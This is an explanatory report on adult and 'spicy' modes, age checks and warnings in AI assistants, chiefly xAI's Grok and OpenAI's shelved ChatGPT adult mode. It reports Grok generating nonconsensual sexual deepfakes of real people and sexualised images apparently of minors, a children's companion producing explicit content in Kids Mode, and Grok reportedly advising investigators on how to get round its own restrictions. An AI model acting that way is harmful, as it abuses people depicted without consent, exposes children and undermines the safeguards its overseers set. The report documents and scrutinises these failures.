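# Adult and unrestricted modes in AI assistants: opt-in switches, age checks and warnings

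## What is a mature mode, and what stands between a user and it?

A mature mode is a setting under which an AI assistant produces or shows sexual or otherwise less restricted content that it withholds in its ordinary state. The assistants in question include general chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, and voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. Companies have their own names for the setting. Grok has an "NSFW" switch (short for "not safe for work") and a mode called "spicy". Venice, a smaller chat service, has a "Mature Filter" that users turn off. OpenAI planned an adult mode for ChatGPT and then shelved it. (xAI has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI; the old name serves here for both.)

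A gate is any step a user must get through before the mode works, such as an age check, a warning, a payment or a hard-to-find menu.

Suppose a novelist is writing a love story with a chatbot, and the chatbot keeps ending scenes before the sex. She has heard that a setting will fix this, but first she has to find it. According to Venice's *How do I disable the Mature Filter?*, a user of that service can open the chat history drawer, pick Preferences and flip a toggle, or use another toggle in the model selector by the prompt bar. She also has to want to turn the mode on, since someone who comes across the switch can leave it alone. We therefore can't tell from the number of people using a mode whether everyone else disliked the idea or never opened the menu.

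Then the product may check her age by asking for a birth year, a selfie or a photo of her passport. Next, it shows a warning, and she taps to confirm. When an Alexa user switches on the "Sassy" voice style, for example, Amazon warns of explicit language and "mature subject matter", according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Alexa+ gets a new adults-only “Sassy” mode*. She may also have to pay, since Venice lets only its Pro users turn the filter off.

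Real products leave out some of these steps and reorder others. Each remaining step adds friction, meaning the time, effort, money or privacy a user gives up to get past it. A toggle takes our novelist a few seconds. A passport photo adds more friction, and how much more depends on what she thinks will happen to the picture.

A mode is default-off if it stays inactive until the user switches it on. When a mature mode is default-off, a user who does nothing never sees its content. A restriction can also be default-off. Grok has a Kids Mode that limits mature content, but a household that does nothing gets Grok without it. Internet Matters' *Grok safety*, a guide for parents, tells them to open the menu, find Kids Mode in the settings, turn on one toggle, turn on another to require a PIN, and choose the PIN. This is about as much work as unlocking a mature mode, but here the person who wants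 less mature content has to do it.

### What the switch changes

Some switches only affect what one user sees of material that already exists, and other people may still see it unblurred. In the section of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for Australian residents, xAI points users to a control under Settings > Data Control that limits their exposure to media that may contain adult content. Vodafone's *Grok*, another guide for parents, describes what looks like the same control as a choice to blur mature imagery.

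Other switches change what the model will generate. The current example in ChatGPT restricts content when turned on. According to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, the setting makes the chatbot more cautious about graphic violence, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and a few other topics such as extreme dieting. Adults can find it under Settings > Safety, and a change may apply only to conversations started afterwards. Teenagers cannot switch it off themselves, though a parent with a linked account may be able to. OpenAI adds that the setting does not create a separate mode or guarantee that every response will be appropriate.

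A switch can also change the assistant's persona or voice. Amazon offers four styles for Alexa+, the newer version of its assistant: Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy. Sassy adds sarcasm and "occasional censored profanity", requires additional security checks in the Alexa app, and is unavailable when Amazon Kids is enabled. Amazon says all four styles change Alexa's tone but not its capabilities. That is a fair description of mild changes in tone, but some personas also act as content settings. xAI's *Consumer FAQs* (2025) presents an "unhinged" Grok as another style of conversation and says the results may be objectionable, inappropriate and offensive.

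Developers have their own controls, which the public never sees. Outside developers use an API (application programming interface) to build a company's model into their own products. Google's API for its Gemini models lets them adjust filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round the filters. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the system rates the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and the developer picks a threshold for each category. "Block most" stops anything rated low or above, "block some" stops medium and high, "block few" stops only high, and "off" stops nothing.

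The rating behind those thresholds measures how likely content is to be unsafe, not how bad it is. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might be rated as more probably unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though most readers would call the slashing worse. Similarly, an obvious but tame sex scene could trigger the sexual filter while a veiled but much nastier one passes.

Google leaves all these adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because it considers the models safe enough on their own for most uses. This is the opposite of a mature mode that is off by default, since developers have to opt in to the restrictions. The filters are classifiers separate from the model, so turning them off removes a second check on its output but doesn't make the model itself less likely to refuse a request. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* also describes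 a halfway setting, "block none", which blocks nothing but still gives developers the ratings to use in their own moderation. Choosing "off" removes the ratings too.

These differences matter because the person who sets the switch is often not the person who gets the content. An app's users may not know that a threshold exists, or where the developer set it. A parent can loosen ChatGPT's setting on a teenager's account. Alexa's styles are set per device, so when one adult picks Sassy for a kitchen speaker, everyone who uses that speaker gets it.

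### What stays blocked

A mature mode loosens some limits and leaves others in place. xAI states in its *FAQ* that "Enabling NSFW does not turn off moderation," evidently because enough users complained that they still ran into refusals after enabling it. Whatever the user's settings or subscription, xAI blocks sexual content involving minors, as well as nonconsensual intimate imagery (sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent). Google similarly lets developers choose thresholds, but its protections against child exploitation run on every prompt and response, and nobody outside Google can turn them off.

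xAI's rules for users forbid some of the same things that its filters are supposed to stop. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers consumers, developers and businesses alike, and ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, from a website that tracks such documents, quotes its clause against "undressing or nudifying real persons". A rule of this kind tells a user what xAI may punish. Whether the software refuses is another matter. Testers for the American non-profit Common Sense Media still found it relatively easy to get revealing fake images of real people out of Grok in January 2026, after xAI had tightened its restrictions, as they report in Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026).

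Some content stays prohibited even with the NSFW switch on, at least on paper, while other content becomes available. Users can't easily tell which is which, because xAI does not publish its specific moderation rules and its support staff cannot supply them. The company's reason is that it keeps updating its safety systems to prevent misuse, and publishing the rules could also help people looking for gaps. As a result, an honest adult who enables NSFW has to learn by trial and error what it allows, even though she can lose her account for repeated attempts at prohibited content.

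### Four ways to establish an age

Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age or age band. There are four kinds, and companies often combine them.

- *Self-declaration* means that the user states an age or birth year and nobody checks it. Common Sense Media found that the Grok app relied on this at signup, while the Grok website did not ask at all.
- *Age estimation* means that software infers age from a face or another physical trait. X, the social network on which Grok also runs, offers it in the form of a live selfie that an AI system assesses.
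- *Age prediction* means that software infers from account behaviour whether a user is probably under 18. In OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the company gives as examples of its signals the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed.
- *Age verification* means confirming an age against a document or another trusted record. For ChatGPT an outside company, Persona, can read the date of birth on a government ID and check that the photo matches a selfie.

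The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in *Age Assurance Online* (2026) that age prediction cannot work on first contact, because the user has not yet shown any behaviour to base it on. The institute therefore regards age prediction as a possible backup but a poor primary check.

OpenAI combines age prediction with other age checks. A person gives a date of birth when opening an account, but the prediction system may later classify the account as probably belonging to someone under 18, which overrides the stated date. The account then switches to a restricted version called ChatGPT for Teens, and the holder gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. A misclassified adult can leave the restricted version by sending a selfie or a photo of her ID to Persona, a company she may never have heard of. This takes a few minutes, and once she passes,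 OpenAI stops running predictions on the account. Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate.

Users can't reliably tell from the on-screen label which kind of age check they are getting. OpenAI calls the Persona step "age verification", but in some countries Persona may ask only for a live selfie, which is estimation. X says it "estimates" age from an email address or phone number, neither of which is a physical trait, and it treats an account opened in 2012 or earlier as a highly reliable signal on its own.

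Some checks that look like age assurance don't establish a user's age. ConsumerAffairs reports that turning on Alexa's Sassy style on an iPhone can require Face ID, Apple's face-recognition lock. Face ID confirms that the user's face matches one enrolled on the phone, so a fourteen-year-old with her own phone would pass. The step might stop a child who has borrowed a parent's phone. Amazon itself refers only to security checks.

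### Exposure and informed choice

Any such gate raises the questions of who ends up exposed to the content and whether the people who switch the mode on know what they are choosing.

Keeping minors out and informing adults are separate questions, because an age check can do the first without the second. After an ID check confirms that our novelist is 41, she doesn't know whether the mode will write one frank chapter or start flirting with her, what it will still refuse, or how to return to the standard mode.

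In some products, the user is never asked to choose. When an account leaves ChatGPT for Teens because its holder turns out to be 18 or older, OpenAI automatically turns off the "Reduce sensitive content" setting. The holder can turn it back on if she knows that it exists and has changed. An adult who went through the age check because she was tired of being treated as a teenager therefore also gets looser limits on sexual and violent roleplay, without being asked separately. X describes something similar for sensitive media: people it judges to be under the age threshold get restrictive settings by default, and people over it should be able to see the material. Both designs may separate adults from minors reasonably well, but they use the result of the age check in place of the adult's own decision.

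The opposite failure is also possible. If a warning states exactly what will and won't appear, but the only age check is a button marked "I am 18", a fifteen-year-old can understand the warning and tap the button. He has made about as informed a choice as anyone, but he is still a minor exposed to adult content.

A mature mode also affects some people who never see its opt-in switch, age check or warning. The effect is mild for a family within earshot of a kitchen speaker, but serious for someone whose holiday photo a stranger feeds into an image generator. Oregon and Virginia have sued xAI over sexual images made with Grok. According to Engadget's *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*, Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, accuses the company of misleading millions of X account holders about whether their images were safe on the platform. The courts have yet to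 test that allegation. Those account holders include people who never used a "spicy" setting, so a warning shown only to users of that setting could not have informed them.

The two questions also need different evidence. Counting the people who got through a gate, and how many of them were minors, would largely answer the first. Answering the second requires asking users what they thought they were switching on and comparing their answers with what they got.

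## What did Grok ask of users before showing sexual content?

For most of 2025, Grok users only had to pick an option from a menu or type something suggestive to see sexual content. In some places they also had to give a birth year, which nobody checked. xAI has since added, removed and reworded the controls so often that a description of them can be wrong a month later.

The rules also depend on where someone uses Grok. It runs in a phone app, on a website and inside X, where a user can tag @grok in a public post and get a public reply. Grok on X is covered by X's own terms, not by xAI's consumer terms of October 2026, which were published under the name SpaceXSI.

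### Voices, companions and Kids Mode

In May 2025 xAI told consumers that Grok might respond with "sexual situations" or violence if they chose certain features or typed suggestive or coarse language. It did not mention a setting they had to turn on first. The company held that users direct the conversation and that parents must choose suitable settings for their children. This is a very weak safeguard, even if it reasonably describes how a chatbot works. The minimum age is 13, with a parent's permission, and a child that age can type something suggestive as easily as an adult can.

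Some Grok features had names that gave users a rough idea of what to expect. In voice mode, for example, users could choose a "therapist", "unhinged" or "sexy" personality, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

By July 2025 the app also had companions, which are animated characters with their own personalities. ChannelNews' *Elon Musk Plans to Launch Kid-Friendly AI App Amid xAI Controversy* describes two of them: Ani, a sexualised anime-style character, and Bad Rudi, a foul-mouthed red panda. Outlook Business reported complaints that Ani undressed when users asked, even with Kids Mode on. xAI said people could disable such features, but users said the app behaved inconsistently in Kids Mode. The press was relaying complaints and had not tested the app itself.

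*Are AI Platforms Safe for Kids?*, an undated guide for parents from the non-profit Educate and Empower Kids, reports that three Grok companions rated 18+ required "a small age verification" for racier talk. Common Sense Media's testers found that users could unlock clothing for the characters by keeping up "streaks" of use, and that the app sent notifications inviting people back into conversations, including sexual scenes. A user who agreed to one flirtatious chat had not obviously agreed to receive these invitations.

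xAI had a commercial reason to keep these gates light. The company loosened its limits on sexual material as part of a push to get people to use Grok more, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. The newspaper relied on documents and on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, among others, some of them anonymous. Several meetings, two of its sources said, featured Elon Musk, who runs the company, championing a measure called "user active seconds".

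Musk responded to the complaints about children by promising a separate app, Baby Grok. Parents first got a PIN lock for Kids Mode, which he announced on 20 August 2025 (LatestLY, *Grok Kids Mode*, 2025). On 26 October he posted that "Grok now includes a kids mode". Primetimer (2025) took this to be the arrival of Baby Grok, although users had been complaining about a Kids Mode since July. Musk added that a friend had noticed that its settings were exactly the ones companies demand for "enterprise mode". If so, xAI already had a more restricted Grok for businesses, and families had to go into the settings to get it.

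Once the lock is on, it works only as long as its four-digit PIN stays secret. Educate and Empower Kids warns that a child who knows a parent's usual PINs could easily undo it.

### "Spicy" and the preselected birth year

On 4 August 2025 xAI released Grok Imagine, which generates images and turns them into short videos. Users animating an image chose among four options, including "Spicy". Only subscribers could use the tool until 7 August, when xAI made it free for everyone.

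The name "Spicy" did not make clear whether the mode would produce nudity. PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) reports that an xAI employee, Mati Roy, wrote in a post he later deleted that the mode "can do nudity". Grok described it more vaguely, as adding "provocative elements". Most early users found nudity slightly tricky to get, but one posted with surprise that Grok had undressed the AI-generated model when she chose "Spicy".

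Jess Weatherbed, a journalist at The Verge, got topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift on her first try, "without me even specifically asking the bot to take her clothes off". RAINN's *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*, from the American anti-sexual-violence organisation, quotes her account as a warning of what was to come. Weatherbed had opted in to "Spicy", but a user couldn't tell from that word that she was about to make a fake nude of a real woman.

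Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025) describes the age screens users saw when they tried to use "Spicy" mode. A coalition of fifteen consumer, privacy and child-safety groups sent the letter, dated 14 August, to American regulators. On a phone, a pop-up asked for a year of birth, with 2000 already selected. On the web there were two buttons. "I am 18 or over" stood out in white text on a black background, while "I am not over 18" was in ordinary text with no highlighting.

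The groups called these dark patterns, meaning interfaces that steer users towards an answer they might not otherwise give, and argued that both screens pushed people to claim to be adults whatever their age. The letter contains no data on how many minors tapped through. But on the phone screen, a twelve-year-old who pressed the button without changing the year would leave the same answer as a user born in 2000. xAI therefore could not have used those answers to count its adult users, even if everyone who entered a year did so honestly.

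The coalition wanted regulators to act, so its reading of the law deserves some caution. But the coalition describes the product in specific terms and notes, in xAI's favour, that on 11 August the tool did not offer "Spicy" for real photos that users uploaded. The groups objected that xAI could remove this limit at any time, and that an image generated from scratch could still resemble a real person.

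The limit does seem to have changed. In late October, the technology site PiunikaWeb (2025) reported on angry users whose "spicy" videos from uploaded images had suddenly stopped getting through moderation, so at least some such videos must have gotten through before.

### What a teenager's account could reach

The most detailed outside test of Grok's gates is Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* (2026), which also found that fake images of real people were still easy to make. From November 2025 to 22 January 2026, testers used accounts for users aged 13 to 17 on the iPhone app, the website and the @grok account on X, with free and paid plans. They tested text, voice, images, video and companions, each with Kids Mode on and off. In the app, they gave a true teenage age on some accounts and a false adult age on others.

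The lack of any age question on the website seems inconsistent with the "18 or over" button from August. xAI may have removed the button before the tests, or the testers may never have reached the one screen where it appeared.

In the app, the features available depended on the age a user stated. Users who said they were under 18 got the default chat, two children's voice modes ("Kids Story Time" and "Kids Trivia Game") and one companion, a polite red panda called Good Rudi. Teenagers who paid could also generate images. Users who entered an adult birth date got every feature, including erotic companions and the "sexy" and "romantic" modes. The app did not reassess users' ages later, and Grok continued as before even when testers mentioned teachers, parents or high school relationships, or said they were underage. Occasionally it asked whether the user was 18 and accepted a yes.

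So a teenager had to lie once to get into the adult version. More damagingly, teenagers who gave their real age were not protected either. In long conversations, Good Rudi began replying in the voices of the adult companions and produced explicit sexual content, even with Kids Mode enabled. Testers also got sexualised images in Kids Mode. A better age check would not have helped these users, because xAI already had their correct age and the restricted version itself produced the content.

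Common Sense Media writes that teenagers on the website had full access to Grok's features, "including adult companions", but xAI stated in July 2026 that companions were available only in the iPhone app and that it had no plans to bring them to the web or Android. Either xAI had removed companions from the website by then, or the assessment was too broad on this point.

The testers acknowledge that their results describe Grok as of 16 January 2026, that they may have missed some harmful outputs, and that they did not use sophisticated techniques for defeating filters, because most teenagers couldn't use them. The assessment gives examples instead of rates, so a reader can't tell whether Good Rudi went wrong in most long conversations or a few. Because the testers were posing as teenagers, they established what a fourteen-year-old could reach, but not how many fourteen-year-olds reached it.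 Common Sense Media was also not a neutral party, since it had signed the coalition's letter in August. These limits do not account for an explicit reply to an account marked as a child's.

### People who never opted in

In December 2025 xAI opened Grok's image tools to all users of X. Users could then reply to a stranger's photo, tag @grok and tell it to undress the person or change her clothes, and the result would appear in public. In Common Sense Media's description of the trend on X, users just typed an instruction, although Oregon's and Virginia's lawsuits centre on "spicy mode".

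The person who made the request arguably opted in by typing it, but the woman in the photo and the people who came across the picture while scrolling did not.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok generated and posted about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, or roughly 190 a minute. Around 23,000 of them appeared to depict children, or one about every 41 seconds. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images* notes that these are estimates from the group's research, not a confirmed count of illegal images.

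Such estimates are rough. Common Sense Media cites a Bloomberg figure of nearly 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour in early January, while the Center's total works out at more than 11,000 an hour. The two figures cover different periods and perhaps use different definitions, so the gap doesn't prove either wrong. Neither measures how many people were exposed, and IBTimes UK's *Oregon and Virginia Sue Elon Musk's SpaceX Under Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) notes that it remains unclear how widely the images circulated or how many individuals appeared in them.

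In the company's first public response, X's safety team put the responsibility on users, reminding them that they could lose their accounts and face legal consequences for prompting Grok for illegal content. It announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026), where CSAM means child sexual abuse material. Musk later wrote that he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok, and that when "adversarial hacking" of prompts produced something unexpected, the company fixed the bug immediately.

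Musk denied only that Grok had made naked images, which doesn't answer Bloomberg Law's report or the Center's estimate. *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) had reported on 2 January that Grok published images of minors in minimal clothing, which X later took down. The Center was also estimating sexualised images, which need not show nudity.

X users can filter sensitive media out of what they see. *X (formerly 'Twitter')*, a guide for families on the Welsh government's education site Hwb, tells parents to open "Sensitive media" in X's settings and select "Never show this" for each type of content. Parents have to do this on the child's account, several menus deep. The filter can only work on images that X treats as sensitive, which may not include a faked image of a woman in a bikini.

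In March 2026, X added a toggle to its upload menu that stops Grok from altering a picture. Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* credits xAI and X for not hiding the toggle but calls it a token gesture. It covers only photos that users upload themselves, so it does little for a woman whose ex-boyfriend uploads her picture. People who find an image of themselves can ask xAI to remove it, even without an account. In *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026), xAI promises to remove the content in valid reports within 48 hours, though others may see it before then.

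Unwanted content may turn up in private use as well. Gizmodo obtained complaints from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. One alleges that Grok produced "many disturbing pictures and video generations without prompt", including the user with no clothes on and a child being harmed. Novak (2026), in *‘I Want Everything Completely Uncensored’*, could not verify the complaints, and xAI did not answer his questions. A single unverified complaint can't establish that this happened, let alone that it happens often, but an opt-in screen would not prevent the failure it describes.

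### Payment as a gate

On 9 January 2026, Grok began telling most users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. The standalone app still let people generate images for free, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The paywall therefore applied to images made and posted publicly on X, where they had caused the most outrage, and users could avoid it by switching to the standalone app.

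A full paywall would have shut out nearly everyone. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, reported about 117 million monthly Grok users as of March 2026 and about 1.9 million people paying for premium products, according to Chowdhry in *SpaceX*. Even if all those subscribers used Grok, they would make up less than 2% of its users. Charging users also doesn't verify that they are adults or that the person in the photo agreed. Lawmakers and victims called the move "insulting" and "not effective", according to Nolan (2026) in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*. Common Sense Media's *Grok AI Chatbot Not Safe for Teens* described it as a business model that put profits ahead of children's safety.

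Virginia alleges a profit motive in its lawsuit of 23 November 2026. The state claims that the paywall raised X's mobile in-app purchase revenue by 18% in a single day, while the app and website stayed free and could produce even more graphic content, according to FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026). No court has tested the claim, and the figure covers only one day and includes all in-app purchases on X. People may have paid to keep making sexual images, but they may also have paid to make ordinary pictures after losing free access.

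The company soon went further than the paywall, announcing on 14 January that it had blocked the @grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. The block applied to everyone on X, including subscribers, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). If it works, such a block protects the person in the photo better than a paywall, which a harasser can get past by paying a monthly fee.

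It worked only in part. xAI also restricted images of people in revealing clothing, but only in places where generating them was illegal. On 15 January, Common Sense Media's testers used a free account to get the revealing fakes mentioned earlier. In February, Reuters found that Grok would make sexualised images even when a prompt stated that the subject had not consented. Shortly before Virginia sued, its investigators again reported uneven enforcement and said Grok sometimes advised them on how to get round its restrictions, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*. The company says it acted promptly to tighten protections when it learned of misuse. X's safety team says it has taken steps to block such requests and has worked with law enforcement.

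### How much of Grok's use is this?

In June 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that two recent xAI employees estimated that "well over half" of Grok's traffic came from pornographic images and videos, adult role-play or other NSFW activity. Gruber (2026) reproduces the passage. Herald Business, in its account of the report, adds that even Grok's coding model received a significant share of pornographic requests, apparently because it was cheaper to use.

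The evidence for such a striking number is thin, since the reports in several outlets all trace back to the same two people. They also left unclear what they meant by traffic. A high-quality video uses far more computing power than a chat message, as xAI explains to subscribers, so the share of requests could be very different from the share of computing. Neither would show the share of users involved, because a small group making videos all day could account for a lot of traffic even if most users never used Grok for sexual content.

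If the estimate is even roughly right, though, mature content is a major part of how people use xAI's products, and a stricter gate would reduce that use a good deal. The detail about the coding model, if true, also shows the limits of a gate on one product, since some users had apparently found a cheaper way to get the content through a model meant for programmers.

### Paying and still getting blocked

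Some users complained to the FTC that Grok had become more restrictive. One, from New Jersey, had used it for creative writing since December and wrote in May 2026 that it now refused to write scenes such as a kidnapping and lectured about morality. Another, from Minnesota, had taken a discounted subscription at $10 a month and reported that, after a couple of weeks, moderation blocked every attempt to rerun prompts and images that had previously worked. Novak reports that the phrase "bait and switch" appears often in the complaints.

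He had only a partial view of it. The FTC counted 873 complaints mentioning Grok but released only 153, many of them about cancellations or usage limits, and people who complain to a regulator are not typical customers. But trade press reports from that spring are similar. On 30 April, PiunikaWeb (2026) described subscribers who could create new images but got a "Content Moderated" notice when they tried to edit them, even when the figures were fully clothed. One subscriber had added clothes to a generated character but couldn't remove them. By 1 May, edits were working in one part of the app and still failing in others. A circulating support message attributed the problem to a bug, though PiunikaWeb doubted that the message was genuine.

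PiunikaWeb also reports that Grok wrongly accused some users of requesting child abuse material and locked them out of their accounts.

xAI's reply to such users is the one quoted earlier, that moderation stays on. That is a defensible policy, but a customer would find it more useful to know before she pays than after.

### The NSFW setting in late 2026

PiunikaWeb reported that xAI removed Grok's NSFW preference toggle in March 2026. The same month, Musk posted that Grok Imagine now followed the standard of R-rated films, according to Netflix Junkie's *Elon Musk’s Grok Is at Par With ‘R-Rated’ Movie Standards* (2026), though Netflix Junkie is an entertainment site and not the strongest source. By July, xAI was again answering questions from people who had "enabled NSFW", which suggests that it had restored the toggle or moved the function elsewhere.

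For the other controls, the record shows fairly well what a user met before changing anything.

| Control or feature | Where and when | Starting state | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kids Mode | App, 2026 | Off until someone turns it on; the PIN needs another toggle | Internet Matters |
| "Spicy" video | App and website, August 2025 | One of four options, after a self-declared age | Consumer Federation of America |
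| Adult voices and companions | App, November 2025 to January 2026 | Open to anyone who gave an adult birth date | Common Sense Media |
| Adult features generally | Website, November 2025 to January 2026 | Open, with no question about age | Common Sense Media |
| Image generation and editing by @grok | X, from 9 January 2026 | Closed to most users until they subscribed | Bloomberg Law |
| NSFW setting | App and website, late 2026 | Unsettled | xAI, Vodafone |

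The sources for the last row seem to conflict. xAI writes about "enabling NSFW", which implies that the setting is off until a user turns it on. Vodafone describes an option to blur mature imagery, which implies that users see it until they choose to blur it. These might be different controls under one label, one that unlocks generation and another that hides results. xAI may also set different defaults by age or country. It is unclear from xAI's public pages whether Grok's main mature mode is off by default for an ordinary adult.

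The documented protections for teenagers have also changed. Around the end of 2025, eSafety warned that Grok had no content filters for young people, a harsher assessment than what Common Sense Media found in the app. A year later, Vodafone described automatic filters for under-18s, and xAI promised safeguards for minors "as required by applicable law" in its October terms. Those filters work only if xAI knows who is under 18. The terms allow xAI to import the date of birth from a user's X profile when they sign in to Grok with an X account, but that date may be only what the user typed in.

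## What did OpenAI plan for verified adults, and why was it shelved?

xAI released its sexual features first and added many of the restrictions after people complained. OpenAI announced an adult mode in October 2025, worked on it for about five months and put it on hold before anyone outside the company could use it. Most of the information about it therefore comes from posts by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a few statements by spokespeople, and insiders who talked to newspapers.

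### What ChatGPT was allowed to write

OpenAI was considering the idea before the announcement. The first edition of the Model Spec, its rulebook for its models, came out in May 2024 and included the rule "Don't respond with NSFW (not safe for work) content", which covered profanity, extreme gore and erotica. But the company also said it was exploring whether it could allow such content in "age-appropriate contexts". Joanne Jang, who helped write the document, told the American broadcaster NPR that OpenAI wanted to give people as much control as the law and other people's rights allowed, but she ruled out deepfakes, or faked images of real people (Michigan Public, 2024). By February 2025 OpenAI was calling the idea a "grown-up mode", The Decoder reported.

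OpenAI's (2025) edition of 27 October, published about two weeks after Altman's announcement, still described this mode as something the company was exploring. It banned sexual content involving minors in all circumstances. It classed erotica as "sensitive" content, a milder category that the model could produce in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other suitable contexts.

The document's own example suggests that "artistic" would not cover the novelist from earlier. In it, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the approved reply keeps the sexual tension but leaves out the explicit details. The novelist would get a little more help with a scene she had already written, because the model could translate, summarise or proofread a user's own sensitive text as long as it added no new sensitive material.

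In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to the Model Spec, which tell the model to take extra care with romantic or sexualised roleplay, among other subjects. Adults who wanted erotica seem to have gained little in practice. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper column, said in September that they still ran into the platform's restrictions.

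### Five months of moving dates

In mid-October 2025, Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. OpenAI planned to release it in December and was confident it could keep minors out of explicit conversations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The billionaire Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, quickly criticized the plan. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", according to Fortune (2025).

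OpenAI did not release the mode in December and moved the date to the first quarter of 2026. At the start of March it delayed the mode again. Around mid-March, according to Futurism, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company aimed to launch in about a month. On 25 March, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely.

A spokesperson confirmed to that newspaper that the erotic model was "on hold" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). OpenAI left open the possibility of returning to the idea, although some headlines said the company had dropped it. It gave no date, and when the news agency AFP asked for more, it said it had "nothing further to add".

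OpenAI does not appear to have revived the plan by the end of November 2026, and its latest moves have been to tighten limits. On 16 November it announced a warning screen and a 24-hour account suspension for people who try to get sexual material involving children out of ChatGPT, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. A month earlier, the attorneys general of eight American states had sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The new measures concern illegal material, which no version of the adult mode would have allowed, but having to defend itself in such cases gives OpenAI an obvious reason not to release an erotic chatbot.

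### What the mode would have included

OpenAI confirmed some parts of the design, and others are known only from the press.

| Element | What the plan was | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | Verified adults only | Altman's announcement |
| How OpenAI would tell who was an adult | Mainly age prediction, without an ID check for everyone | Press report (The Next Web) |
| Erotic text | Allowed | Altman's announcement, and a spokesperson who called it smut, not pornography |
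| Explicit images, audio and video | Excluded | Press report (The Wall Street Journal) |
| Opt-in, and off until the user turns it on | Unclear | No public confirmation |

The row on images, audio and video relies on Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which relays the Journal's reporting. If the report was right, this limit would have avoided much of the trouble that Grok caused. A stranger can't use a text-only mode to alter someone's holiday photo, although he could still ask for a story about her. The limit would do much less to stop users from growing too attached to the chatbot, since attachment can form through conversation alone.

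The word "verified" in Altman's post may also have given users reason to expect a stricter check than OpenAI planned. If the company relied mainly on age prediction, it would have let many users in because their behaviour looked adult, without checking any documents.

The last row of the table matters most for the question of choice. The name "adult mode" suggests that adults would have had to turn it on, but OpenAI could also have loosened the limits for everyone it judged to be an adult. Similarly, the "Reduce sensitive content" setting already turns off automatically when an account leaves the teen version of ChatGPT. An adult who did nothing would have seen no difference if the mode were opt-in, but if it were automatic, she might have discovered the change when a love scene went further than she expected.

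Users were also unsure what OpenAI was promising. In a thread on OpenAI's forum calling for an age-verified adult mode, one person wrote that ChatGPT had said it would never allow explicit content, despite Altman's post, and asked what counted as erotica. A chatbot is a poor source on its maker's plans, but the question was a good one, because users can't tell from a spokesperson's distinction between smut and pornography where a scene will stop.

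### Why OpenAI wanted it

Altman argued mainly that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". He compared the mode to R-rated films, which society keeps from children but allows for adults. He said OpenAI would still refuse content that harms others and treat users in a mental-health crisis differently, but would otherwise help people pursue their own goals "without being paternalistic".

Altman also argued that ChatGPT's restrictions, which OpenAI had adopted out of caution over users' mental health, made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. According to the Model Spec, many users and developers had also supported a grown-up mode after its first edition came out. This is OpenAI's own account of its feedback, without numbers, and people who want a feature are more likely to write in than people who don't care.

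Adult content could also make money, at least in principle. In a second article that October, Fortune noted that sexual content had been a top draw for AI tools almost since the boom in generated images and text began in 2022. It added that the companies that offered such content early had run into legal trouble and abuse.

The film comparison works for deciding who gets access, but it works less well for what happens afterwards. A film is the same for every viewer and ends after two hours, whereas a chatbot responds to the user and is available again the next evening. OpenAI's own advisers were worried about this difference.

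### Who objected, and to what

OpenAI announced a council of outside experts on well-being and AI on 14 October 2025, within a day of Altman's post. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the members' role as advising, posing questions and helping define healthy interactions with AI. The members have no power to stop a product.

The council unanimously opposed the adult mode when OpenAI briefed its members in January 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They warned that AI-generated erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and that minors would find ways to access the mode. One member, referring to people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company kept working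 on the mode for another two months.

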